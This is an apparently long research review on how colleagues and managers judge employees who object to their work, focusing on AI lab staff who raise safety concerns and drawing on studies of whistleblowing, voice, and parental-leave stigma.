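Seniority made speaking up easier. A very senior participant joked that he would talk about anything, though he might have been more cautious when he was younger. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company said something she thought was wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken. Another participant worried that criticising people's projects could affect who would collaborate with her.

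A manager's presence didn't always silence people. One team of three played with its manager, and the other members said they could speak freely. Their job in ethics review was to find problems, so they may have felt freer to speak in front of a manager than other workers would.

Teams could also dismiss a concern as out of scope without disputing it. One participant described a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models at a big meeting, without effect, because the team had been told to use the models. This response is kinder than telling the objector she is wrong, but it gives her no argument to answer.

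Checklists might reduce the stigma of raising concerns. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some workers feared that pushing for fairness would hurt their careers or get them called troublemakers. A checklist gave them a legitimate reason to raise the subject. But a checklist covers only the problems its writers thought of. Participants in the card game found their companies' ethics forms narrow, and a checklist is unlikely to have a place for an engineer to say that a product shouldn't exist.

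Someone can also lose standing without anyone disapproving of her, if colleagues admire others more. In September 2026 Reuters reported researchers' accounts that labs celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. A fairly innocent explanation is that everyone can see a finished model, but nobody can see an accident that a delay prevented. Even so, the effect on what a researcher chooses to work on could be much the same as if the lab had meant to discourage caution.

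### When objecting is the job

Some employees are hired to raise objections. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the sample probably leaves out those with the most to lose. Four of those who agreed to an interview would not let the researchers record them.

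Product teams were usually friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because companies judged teams on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users. An objection could make colleagues miss their targets, and perhaps a promotion. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team in delaying a launch. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, said that being very loud about slowing down was risky.

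Some staff protected themselves by not sounding like objectors. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This was sensible, and it probably got problems fixed that a blunter colleague could not have. But it works only if fixing the problem also improves the product. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

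Another interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started his previous company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection or enough seniority to make the decision. He didn't report any punishment, so an exit interviewer who asked only about retaliation would have missed his reason for leaving.

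Frequent reorganisations made the work even harder. The same intern had three managers in three months. Staff without formal authority depend on colleagues who know and trust them, and a reorganisation can suddenly remove those colleagues. A new manager will soon learn that an employee is delaying a launch, but may not know about her years of good work.

Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. One woman of colour said that those most invested in the work had often experienced discrimination themselves, and she felt she had to speak up whenever she saw something terrible happening. Several people mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, who left in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The interviews can't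 show whether companies punish marginalised staff more harshly for the same objection. If those staff object more often, they would face more of the consequences even under equal treatment.

More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners felt exhausted and discouraged when colleagues repeatedly put off their fairness concerns or dismissed them as impractical. Ali and colleagues heard similar accounts, but neither study followed people long enough to see whether their careers suffered.

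### Silence and what people fear

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed insiders at the leading labs. One expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. AIWI picked these remarks to support its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, so they can't show what most insiders think. The remarks also predate OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, and insiders might now worry more about being dismissed.

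To reach more people, AIWI has since worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and had promised a report.

The survey needs to check that respondents work at AI labs, but nervous employees want to reveal nothing. AIWI's checks include asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer and monitoring metadata about how people complete the survey. The page that describes this monitoring also promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only metadata that could identify someone, but the employees who read the page most carefully are likely to be those with the most to fear, and some may close it when they see the apparent contradiction.

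*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a different survey, run by the marketing agency Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

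The 82% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts anyone who kept quiet even once about a concern over "safety, capability, or accuracy". An engineer who said nothing when a manager exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy counts the same as one who said nothing about a dangerous model. The figure also includes someone who raised ten concerns but kept quiet about an eleventh. "AI workers" is a loose term too, and could include someone who sets up customer service software for a bank.

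A marketing agency also has an incentive to publish a striking number. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people who work with AI fear being blacklisted, but it doesn't reliably show how common that fear is at OpenAI or Google. If the 42% refers only to those who had stayed silent, about 34% of the whole sample feared blacklisting.

An employer can ease the fear of losing equity by promising not to take it away, as OpenAI did for shares that staff had already earned. The fear of being blacklisted is harder to remove because an employer can't promise what other employers will do.

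People may also say nothing because they haven't noticed a problem, and better protection for those who object wouldn't change that. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

What happens to people who do speak up is harder to find out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed people's career prospects in 13 to 17 of the 30 cases (43% to 57%). Four people received death threats. But these whistleblowers had reported wrongdoing, few of them did so anonymously, and they tended to turn to more independent outsiders over time. An engineer who questions a launch date in a meeting is taking a much smaller step and probably faces much less risk. The cases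 are more relevant to someone thinking of going to a regulator.

### Signing a letter and walking out

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gave lab staff a less exposed way to object. It urged the US government to slow AI development, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by 29 July.

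When Widder and colleagues did their interviews in 2022, one engineer mentioned trying to organise a union on his own. By 2026, DeepMind staff in London were seeking recognition for two unions, and a researcher who signed the letter could see over a thousand other names on it.

The wording probably also made it easier to sign. A government limit would apply to competitors too, so an employee could sign without asking her own employer to fall behind. She could even believe she was helping the company, since a lab that wants to slow down has trouble doing so alone.

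Far more people seem to support a slowdown than signed. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If Jasmine Wang's guess that at most 10% of lab staff signed is right, and lab staff shared the surveyed researchers' views, then for every person who signed, at least four others supported a slowdown but didn't sign.

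Fear is only one possible reason for not signing the letter. Some people may have disliked the wording or the idea of government control, and others may not have seen the letter in time. Signing a letter also takes more conviction than answering a survey.

A letter gives its signatories little help after news coverage ends. A signatory who stops getting projects six months later still has to deal with her manager alone, and may never learn that the same thing happened to another signatory. An organised group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could in principle keep in touch with people and compare what happened to them, which would also produce some of the evidence that researchers lack.

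Jacob Coxon, acting alone, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have earned by staying. This is one of the losses people in the Movchan survey feared, though Coxon chose it and there is no suggestion that Anthropic imposed it.

Giving up money makes a warning more credible, because it is hard to accuse the person of speaking for personal gain. But he also lost his access to what Anthropic was doing and any chance to change a decision from inside. A signatory who stays keeps that access and a chance to influence decisions. Her colleagues may listen to her for years if she is good at her job and the letter hasn't damaged her standing.

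*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses the resignation of Coxon, whom it describes as a Cambridge mathematics graduate, to show students that they may one day face a task they fundamentally disagree with. It suggests first telling the employer or colleagues about the disagreement, which might be enough to change the request. It also warns that if the employer threatens dismissal instead, someone with a mortgage or a family may well give in.

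### Who can afford to object

The engineers in *It's about power* also said that money affected whether they spoke up or acted. Some found it easier to act because they had savings, little debt or no dependants. One no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Others kept quiet to support their families. Two people with the same views could therefore behave differently because of their finances, and a manager could wrongly assume that the silent one was more committed to the company.

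Immigration rules can add to the risk of objecting. An H-1B visa lets a skilled foreigner work in the US for a particular employer. A holder who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. One interviewee said that people in this position take whatever job is available, and that he would leave a job only if he already had another. Besides losing a few months' pay, as a citizen might, an H-1B holder who resigns over a military contract could have to take her children out of school and leave the country.

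Contractors face a different pressure, because their next job depends on keeping the client happy. A contract can protect them from dismissal but not from blacklisting. When an interviewee in the aid sector raised an ethical concern, a director said he couldn't fire them because they were under contract, but that the sector was small and their career in it was pretty much over.

Frontier AI is also a small field, but its labs compete fiercely for experienced researchers, so someone unpopular at one may be welcome at another. Alex Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI after he left DeepMind. A junior engineer whose only reference comes from an angry manager has much less protection.

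Engineers may also have less bargaining power than they used to. The engineer who reported the crane error recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis, every developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two, and he thought this gave developers a duty to be stubborn about ethics. The Indian Express' *Think AI jobs are safer?* describes a July 2026 survey of 1,552 professionals in India by Blind, an anonymous networking platform. In it, 66% of AI and machine learning workers expected layoffs or large cuts in their teams within three to six months. The survey didn't cover objecting, and Indian workers' fears may not match those in San Francisco. But people who expect layoffs have an obvious reason to avoid objecting if it could make their manager more likely to pick them.

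Data workers are usually in the weakest position. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, staff called tutors label data and assess the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had asked tutors to record videos of their faces so Grok could learn to interpret expressions. Some were uneasy about how the company might use their likeness. Business Insider reported that September that tutors had also come across sexually explicit material in their work.

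These objections are more personal than most of those at Google or OpenAI. A tutor who doesn't want to share her facial data or spend the day with explicit material is trying to protect herself, whereas a researcher who opposes a military contract is worried about what the customer will do to other people.

It should be easy for xAI to let a tutor decline a task, since it can ask another tutor without stopping work. But because she is easy to replace, she has little leverage if her manager refuses. In the same month as the report on explicit material, xAI laid off about 500 people from its data annotation team. The company said it was moving from general tutors to specialists, and there is no evidence that it selected people for objecting. Still, a tutor who kept her job would have had good reason to hesitate before declining another request.

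## How managers and colleagues judge people who object

People interviewed about their own objections can't know how colleagues would have judged them if they had kept quiet. In experiments, researchers get closer to an answer by showing some participants a colleague who objects and others a similar colleague who goes along, and comparing the ratings. Field studies are harder to interpret, but researchers can use them to track real employees' ratings, pay and promotions.

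Some of these studies measure how warm or likeable the objector seems, while others measure performance, loyalty or status. Someone can seem less pleasant after objecting and still gain respect, so a lower rating on one measure doesn't imply lower ratings on the others.

### Colleagues who have already gone along

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people judge someone who refuses on principle to do what they have just done themselves. In the first, participants who had made a speech against their own opinions disliked a person who refused to make one. Uninvolved observers liked the person who refused more than one who obeyed.

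The second study, as *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes it, used a task with a racist slant, in which participants saw a line-up of burglary suspects where the obvious culprit was the only African American. They also saw the response of a supposed earlier participant, who in one version refused to choose and called the task "offensive". People who had only observed preferred the refuser to someone who had accused the Black suspect, but people who had just made that accusation themselves disliked the refuser.

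Monin and colleagues think people dislike someone who refuses because the refusal implies criticism of everyone who went along. In the third study, the dislike seemed to come from participants' belief that the person who refused would reject them. In the fourth, participants who had first described a trait or value that mattered to them did not show the dislike, presumably because they felt secure enough to ignore the implied criticism.

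If this is right, an engineer who refuses to remove a safeguard should expect the most hostility from colleagues who recently removed a similar one. People on unrelated projects may well admire her. Objecting early, before many colleagues have done the work, would also draw less hostility, although this is an inference because these studies did not vary the timing.

The explanation is less secure than the pattern suggests. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an academic database of replication studies, lists two attempts to replicate the work, published in 2015 and 2023, as failures. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* disputes the 2015 attempt, which tested whether boosting people's self-confidence reduces their dislike of the person who refuses. The original participants spent eight minutes in a laboratory writing about a quality that made them feel good about themselves,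 and their median essay was 112 words. The replication ran online with no specified writing time, and the median essay was 29 words.

That objection is reasonable, since 29 hurried words may not boost anyone's confidence. But it applies to only one of the two failures, and a finding that depends on such details may not hold in an office.

The claim that involvement matters has better support. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* reports a similar pattern among consumers judging people who made sustainable choices. Participants whose own behaviour was in question were more likely to put down someone who gave moral reasons than someone who gave self-interested ones, while those whose behaviour was not in question rated the moral person more positively. This fits with how some responsible AI staff avoid the word "ethics" and talk about making a better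 product.

### How rank changes the reaction

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, tested whether an objector's formal rank affects how others judge her. They reasoned that people expect senior staff to be assertive and junior staff to carry out instructions. A junior objector breaks that expectation, so she may seem to be disrupting the group to pursue her own agenda.

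In the first of three experiments, 239 full-time workers each recalled a coworker's unethical behaviour that they had done nothing about, most commonly theft, incivility or sexual harassment. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to recall another member of their group who had or hadn't acted, and who was senior or junior. The workers then rated that person.

In the second experiment, 186 full-time employees did a hiring task. The materials made a white man clearly the best candidate and gave a Black man and a white woman profiles that fitted negative stereotypes. All the employees chose the white man. They then read about an earlier participant, invented by the researchers, who had either done the same or refused to choose because the task was biased.

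In the third, 134 students worked online on a business case about a company that might start selling handmade rugs, which manufacturers often make with child labour. Some students received messages from a teammate who refused to finish their part of the report because of the child labour. The teammate was a script, presented as either the team's leader or an ordinary member.

Participants rated warmth on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were:

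| Experiment | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled coworkers | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Rug project | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

Objecting made junior people seem colder in all three experiments. Senior people who objected seemed warmer than those who stayed silent in the first experiment, but colder than those who complied in the other two. In those two, objecting reduced perceived warmth 40% to 50% less for senior people than for junior people.

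The losses in the hiring and rug experiments are very large. In the rug project, the junior objector lost about 1.8 standard deviations of warmth and the leader about 0.8. In the experiment on recalled coworkers, junior objectors lost only about a third of a standard deviation, and this loss was no longer statistically significant when Wellman and colleagues left out their adjustment for how well the participant and the coworker had got on beforehand. That experiment is the closest to real working life, and it gives fairly weak evidence that junior objectors lose warmth and stronger evidence that rank changes the reaction.

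Wellman and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the objectors in the second and third experiments refused a required task, while most of those in the first had only spoken up or taken some other action. If so, an employee who uses a permission to refuse could lose more goodwill than one who raises a concern. The students also had a financial reason to be annoyed, because each member of the team with the best report would receive $50 and a teammate who stopped working made that less likely. An engineer who declines part of a project similarly leaves colleagues with more work or a missed target, whatever they think of her reasons.

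The students also wrote feedback to the teammate. Two people who did not know the hypotheses scored it from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). For an ordinary member, objecting worsened the average score from 1.47 to 3.48. For a leader, the score worsened only from 2.06 to 2.60, which could have been chance. One student told the objector, "I would never again want you as a team member", while another wrote, "I deeply respect you".

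Participants in the second and third experiments said they were unlikely to be openly hostile, such as by pressuring the objector or being unfriendly. Their average answers were below 2 on a seven-point scale, even for junior objectors. The harsher written feedback probably better predicts how a junior objector would be treated at work, because a colleague who would never bully her might still call her difficult in a performance review.

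The results also suggest that staying silent can make people think less of senior staff. In the first experiment, seniors who did nothing about the misconduct seemed less warm than juniors who did nothing. A vice president at a lab who ignores a safety problem may disappoint people who would forgive a new hire for doing the same.

### Managers and challenges to their decisions

Managers don't only judge whether someone is pleasant. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, looked at how they rate employees who speak up in two ways. *Challenging voice* tries to change an accepted policy or practice, while *supportive voice* defends it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises three studies:

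- In data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants, people who used supportive voice received better performance ratings, and those who used challenging voice received worse ones.
- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager. They rated an employee who used challenging voice as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the idea.
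- In 51 teams of four undergraduates planning supplies for a bookshop chain's new music department, challenging voice again went with lower ratings and less support for the speaker's suggestions.

The restaurant data can't show whether the challenges or the low ratings came first. Managers may have marked people down for challenging them, or people who were already struggling may have had more to complain about. The first experiment removes that ambiguity because the researcher wrote the employee's words. But it had only 45 participants, who had no history with the employee and no launch of their own to protect.

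The signalling example at the start of the report left open whether managers would take a concern as a sign of more commitment or less. The closest measure of perceived commitment in these studies is loyalty, and Burris's participants took a challenge as a sign of less loyalty.

Other research has found that employees who speak up get better ratings. Burris et al. (2022) describe two bodies of work, one in which supervisors reward employees for trying to help and another in which managers feel threatened and retaliate by lowering employees' ratings and harming their careers. Both reactions are plausible, and a manager could have both to the same employee. The average rating across many employees would then depend on how many had offered help with the manager's plans and how many had attacked them.

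*What Do Proactive People Do?* (Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, 2001) used data from 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years. Employees who spoke up more had slower salary growth and fewer promotions, while more innovative employees progressed faster. The statistical model included both behaviours together, so the result for speaking up probably reflects cases where it did not come with a successful new idea, though this is an interpretation. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to speak up, but it is some of the most relevant evidence here because it measured actual salaries and promotions, not how people said they would treat an imaginary employee.

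### Suggestions, warnings and standing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of speech as one. MacMillan et al. (2020) distinguish *promotive voice*, which suggests improvements, from *prohibitive voice*, which warns about harm. Both can challenge a manager. For example, a researcher who proposes a new monitoring tool is using promotive voice, while one who says the current monitoring is inadequate is using prohibitive voice, even if they have the same problem in mind.

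A meta-analysis by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) found that employees who suggested improvements (promotive voice) tended to have better job performance, while those who warned about problems (prohibitive voice) tended to have worse. These are correlations, so part of the difference may come from who gives warnings and in what circumstances. People mostly warn when something is going badly, and a manager may rate everyone lower at such a time.

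McClean, Martin and colleagues found a similar split in how speaking up affects status in *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018). In a field study, they asked teams of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, how often each member made suggestions and gave warnings, and later measured each member's status and whom the team would want as its leader. They also ran an experiment with either a male or a female speaker. Men who made suggestions gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women gained no comparable benefit from making suggestions, and neither men nor women gained from giving warnings.

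The women did not lose status for speaking up, whereas there were penalties in Burris's experiments. The gender difference may also be larger at a military academy with a large male majority than elsewhere. But even without a penalty, failing to gain status could affect women's careers. If a man and a woman make equally good suggestions for five years and only he gains status from them, he will probably lead a team before she does.

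In *Speaking Up and Moving Up* (2019), Weiss and Morrison found that people who spoke up gained status because they seemed more confident, more capable and more concerned for others. A warning could in principle create the same impressions, but the listener has to notice the good intention behind it, which is harder for someone who has just heard that their project might hurt people.

Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) make a similar point in *Voice Echoes*, a review of 163 articles, and also describe how one person's reaction can spread to others. A manager who feels threatened may reject an employee's suggestion, and the employee then loses status with coworkers who saw it happen, even if they had no objection to the suggestion themselves.

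A manager's approval can cause trouble too. In research that the review covers, employees whose managers had backed their ideas felt that coworkers envied them. Others had to carry out the changes they had proposed, became overloaded and regretted speaking up. For an engineer deciding whether to report a gap in monitoring, an extra month building the missing monitor could be a bigger deterrent than her manager's disapproval.

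One-off experiments can't capture the effects of objecting repeatedly. The review describes longitudinal research in which making suggestions left employees less depleted, while giving warnings left them more depleted. Depletion made them less likely to speak up again. It seems likely that listeners also tire of someone who brings a warning every week, as happened to the woman on a corporate AI team whose colleagues found her too negative, but these studies are about how speakers feel and don't establish that.

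A good relationship with the manager may not help much either. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes a study whose researchers expected managers to be more receptive to warnings from employees they felt close to, but did not find this. An employee who spends months building trust before raising a concern about a launch may therefore gain less than she hopes, and the launch may happen in the meantime.

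### The same concern from two people

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in two weeks. A safety researcher and a product engineer of the same rank tell the product manager that automated monitoring misses much of what the model does when it uses other software. They show him the same evidence and ask for a delay.

The manager expects the researcher to look for problems, so if junior objectors seem cold because they violate expectations, he should think less badly of her than of the engineer. This inference stretches the evidence, because Wellman and colleagues varied rank, while the researcher and engineer differ in their jobs. The closest test was an extra condition in the hiring experiment, in which the objector had expertise instead of formal authority. The results pointed in the same direction but were weaker. The interviews with responsible AI staff also suggest that the right job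 title offers limited protection once a launch date is at risk.

The manager's expectations also make the researcher's warning less informative. In an invented example, one launch in ten has a serious monitoring gap. The researcher objects to every launch that has one and to 40% of launches that don't. The engineer notices and reports only half of the serious gaps, but objects to just 2% of launches without one. If the manager knows that the researcher objected but not what the engineer thinks, the chance of a serious gap is about 22%. If he knows only that the engineer objected, it is about 74%.

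So the manager will probably take the engineer's warning more seriously, even if he likes her less for giving it. He may stay friendly with the researcher but ignore her. None of the experiments compared these two jobs, so a lab would have to test this prediction.

Colleagues' reactions are harder to predict. The engineer's teammates built the product and may hear her objection as criticism of their work, as Monin and colleagues' explanation would imply. But she helped build it, so she is criticising herself as much as them. A safety researcher from another floor can more easily seem to be looking down on the team. Whether the team would resent the engineer or the researcher more probably depends on how well they already get on with each.

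Either of them could present the concern as a suggestion, such as "Let's launch two weeks later with full monitoring", instead of saying "this launch is unsafe". They would be asking for the same delay, but giving the manager a plan he can present as his own. The research on suggestions and warnings gives some reason to expect the manager to react better to this, though less so for a woman, if McClean and colleagues' results apply to labs. He would still have to give up his launch date, so he might see either version as a challenge. Sometimes staff have no solution to suggest. If they learn to mention only the problems they can fix, the manager will hear least about the ones that nobody knows how to fix.

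Wellman and colleagues recommend that top managers tell everyone that it is appropriate for people at any level to raise ethical questions, and that companies reward those who do. They did not test whether this works. Seeing an engineer get a good project after raising a concern might change what staff expect, but a single email from the chief executive probably wouldn't.

A vice president could also raise the concern on the engineer's behalf. The experiments suggest this would provoke less irritation, but the engineer might lose the credit. In research covered by Nieberle and Fladerer, employees felt more respected when managers adopted their ideas and let them keep the credit. The vice president could ask the engineer privately whether she wants her name attached, since she may know best how her team will react.

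## Careers of people who use flexible-work policies

Many employers offer parental leave and flexible hours that their staff hesitate to use because they expect their careers to suffer. Researchers have studied these policies for decades, sometimes using company records of pay and promotion. No AI lab has published such records for staff who object to their work. A father deciding whether to take leave and an engineer deciding whether to decline a project have much the same worry, that their managers might conclude they aren't committed.

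Studies of leave may understate how much hostility an objector would meet, because an engineer who halts a training run implies that somebody misjudged it, whereas a father at home with a baby isn't criticizing anyone. The studies may also overstate the career damage. Someone who is away for months has less work to show for the year, but an engineer who swaps one project for another works as much as before.

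### Managers who took leave

In *Left behind*, Judiesch and Lyness (1999) studied 11,815 managers at a financial services company. Managers who had taken leave later received fewer promotions and smaller raises than those who hadn't. This held for men and women, whether they took leave for illness or for family responsibilities. However, Wayne and Cordeiro caution in *Who is a Good Organizational Citizen* that the study's sample of men was small.

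The result for illness is a reason to doubt that perceived commitment explains everything, because few managers would think that someone with a serious illness had chosen to put work second. Lost time could explain the pattern for both kinds of leave, as could poor health or family duties that continued after the person came back. The study compared people who took leave with people who didn't, without random assignment.

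Managers who took leave received lower performance ratings only for the year in which they took it, but they also fell behind in pay and promotion. A company that looked only at ratings a year later might have seen no problem. An AI lab that wants to know whether objecting hurts careers should therefore track promotions and raises for several years. OpenAI's check for retaliation comes far too early to find this kind of harm.

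Other studies differ on how large the penalty is, or whether there is one. Wayne and Cordeiro describe a study of managers and professionals that found no link between pregnancy leave and salary, and an experiment in which parental leave didn't affect the rewards that participants recommended for a high performer. A later experiment, Allen and Russell's *Parental Leave of Absence* (1999), found a penalty for taking leave, but only for men.

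In an experiment for a master's thesis, Bingham (2004) found that only repeated leave seemed to hurt an employee's chances of promotion, and that men who had taken two leaves received the lowest ratings. A master's thesis is fairly weak evidence, but if refusing work follows the same pattern, a lab could treat first refusals generously and still discourage an engineer who raises the same objection to every new contract.

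### The manager's guess about the motive

Leslie, Manchester and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Work Practices*, asked whether the career penalty for using a flexible-work policy depends on why managers think the employee uses it. They used survey responses from 482 pairs of employees and managers at the headquarters of a large American company, along with salaries from company records. According to the managers, 77% of the employees used at least one flexible arrangement, usually flexible hours or occasional work from home.

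Overall, managers thought people who used these arrangements were about as committed as people who didn't, but their ratings varied with why they thought people used them. On a seven-point scale for commitment, non-users averaged 5.22. Users whose managers believed they wanted to get more done averaged 5.65, and other users averaged 5.33, which was not reliably different from non-users. These comparisons controlled for employees' self-reported commitment, their performance ratings, and how warm and competent their managers found them. Believing that someone wanted flexibility for personal reasons made no difference to the ratings.

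The researchers then ran an experiment in which 156 people, mostly students, played a manager at a consulting firm. Everyone assessed an employee with the same excellent record, but the personnel file described the employee's hours in one of five ways. Participants rated the employee's commitment and how strongly they would recommend rewards such as high-profile assignments, both out of 7:

| Employee's hours | Perceived commitment | Recommended rewards |
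|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.34 | 5.37 |
| Flexible, no reason given | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Flexible, to serve clients and meet deadlines | 5.76 | 5.23 |
| Flexible, for childcare | 4.64 | 5.08 |
| Flexible, for personal life in general | 4.49 | 5.01 |

Here personal reasons lowered perceived commitment, by about as much for a woman as for a man. Leslie and colleagues suggest that personal reasons may have done less harm at the real company because they were so common there, as signalling theory would predict.

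The evidence about careers is weaker. None of the differences in recommended rewards was statistically significant, and the employee who seemed most committed did slightly worse than the one with standard hours. Leslie and colleagues argue that the motives attributed to employees affect rewards indirectly, because participants who saw more commitment recommended more rewards. In the company, this indirect effect was worth only about $1,000 a year to employees whose managers believed they wanted to be productive, compared with an average salary of about $107,000. The causation could also run the other way, since managers may assume better motives in employees they already think highly of.

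Managers' explanations of why employees used flexible-work policies also had no reliable connection with the reasons the employees gave. Managers were more likely to assume personal reasons if the employee was a parent, even after the researchers accounted for the reasons the parents gave. If managers explain refusals in the same way, an engineer known for complaining could halt a run for good reasons and get little credit for them.

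The theory predicts that a motive that serves the organisation helps an employee's reputation and a self-serving one hurts it, but it isn't obvious how managers would classify an objection. Halting a run that might attack another company arguably serves the lab, which would get the blame for an attack. Refusing military work on moral grounds doesn't serve the lab's interests, but it doesn't give the engineer more free time either. One manager might admire her integrity, while another might think she was putting her conscience ahead of the team.

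An employee who declines a project might do better to give no reason. In the experiment, an employee who had flexible hours and gave no explanation seemed as committed as one with standard hours. Microsoft's 2018 offer to help staff move "for whatever reason" had this advantage. But colleagues would probably guess why someone declined a weapons project, because there are far fewer possible reasons for that than for starting work at ten.

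People can also show commitment in other ways while using a permission. An article by researchers on Childcare Canada's website describes an experiment in which 558 Canadian employees judged a woman on a 12-month leave to be more committed if she actively used a programme for keeping in touch with work. Similarly, an engineer who declines a project could offer to brief her replacement, unless she objects to helping someone else do the work.

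### Colleagues who don't use the policies

A penalty for using a policy may also affect people who have never used it. *Flexibility stigma* is the lower regard people face for using flexible arrangements, or for seeming likely to need them. In *Consequences of Flexibility Stigma Among Academic Scientists and Engineers*, Cech and Blair-Loy (2014) surveyed 506 science and engineering faculty members at a leading American research university, of whom 266 answered.

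The respondents worked 58 hours a week on average, which gave little reason to doubt their dedication. More than 70% said they had a lot of control over how they balanced work and personal life, and fewer than 14% had used one of the university's formal work-life policies.

Cech and Blair-Loy asked faculty whether people in their department considered mothers less committed to their careers, whether they thought the same of fathers, and whether using work-life arrangements often hurt careers. Their answers to the three questions averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so most faculty didn't see much stigma. Women and parents of children under three saw more.

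Faculty who perceived more stigma were less satisfied with the university, reported worse work-life balance, and were more likely to have considered leaving for industry. There was weaker evidence that they were less likely to plan to spend the rest of their careers at the university. These links remained after the researchers controlled for gender, children and whether respondents had used a policy themselves. People may dislike working somewhere that treats their colleagues badly, even if they don't expect to be treated that way.

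The study can't show that stigma caused the dissatisfaction. It was a single survey, and professors who are already unhappy may view their departments more negatively. It also measured what faculty believed about careers rather than how careers turned out. Cech and Blair-Loy cite research on actual outcomes at a financial firm, where managers who had taken even a few days of sick leave to look after an ill child earned less than otherwise similar managers.

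If the pattern holds at AI labs, punishing one objector could drive out several people who would never have objected. A lab could investigate this by asking all its staff whether colleagues who decline work seem less committed, then checking a year or two later whether those who answered yes were more likely to leave.

### How leave spread in Norway

Norwegian parents could share most of their paid leave before 1993, but only about 3% of fathers took any. The government then reserved four weeks for fathers of children born from 1 April that year. About 35% of the newly eligible fathers took leave, so many men seem to have been willing to take it, but not under the old rules.

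Dahl, Løken and Mogstad (2013), in *Peer Effects in Program Participation*, used the cutoff date to test whether one man's leave influenced his colleagues. This is normally hard to tell because people who work together share a boss and often have similar attitudes. But whether a baby arrived in late March or early April was mostly luck, because the government had announced the date less than nine months ahead and couples had little chance to plan around it. The study also excluded births within a week of the cutoff, in case some parents had delayed them.

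Dahl and colleagues then looked at male coworkers who had their first child later. All of these men had access to the reserved weeks, and they differed only in whether their coworker's baby had arrived before or after the cutoff. The study used only workplaces where exactly one male employee had a child within six months of the cutoff, so that it was clear whose example was being measured. Most of these workplaces were fairly small, and the median worker had 26 coworkers.

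Having a colleague who was an eligible father raised a coworker's chance of taking leave by 3.5 percentage points. Eligibility raised that colleague's own chance by only about 32 points, because many eligible men still didn't take leave. A colleague who took leave because of the reform therefore raised a coworker's chance by 11 points (3.5 divided by 0.317). Without such a colleague, about 67% of coworkers took leave. The effect between brothers was about 15 points, while next-door neighbours had no detectable influence.

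Before the reform, fathers had worried that employers and colleagues would think them less invested in their careers if they took leave. Dahl and colleagues think that a colleague's leave showed coworkers how the employer would really react. The coworkers probably didn't need a colleague to learn about the leave or how to apply, since the scheme was simple and well known. The size of the effect supports this explanation: it was 15 points in workplaces where staff had stayed less than ten years on average, and only about 3 points where they had stayed longer and presumably felt safer.

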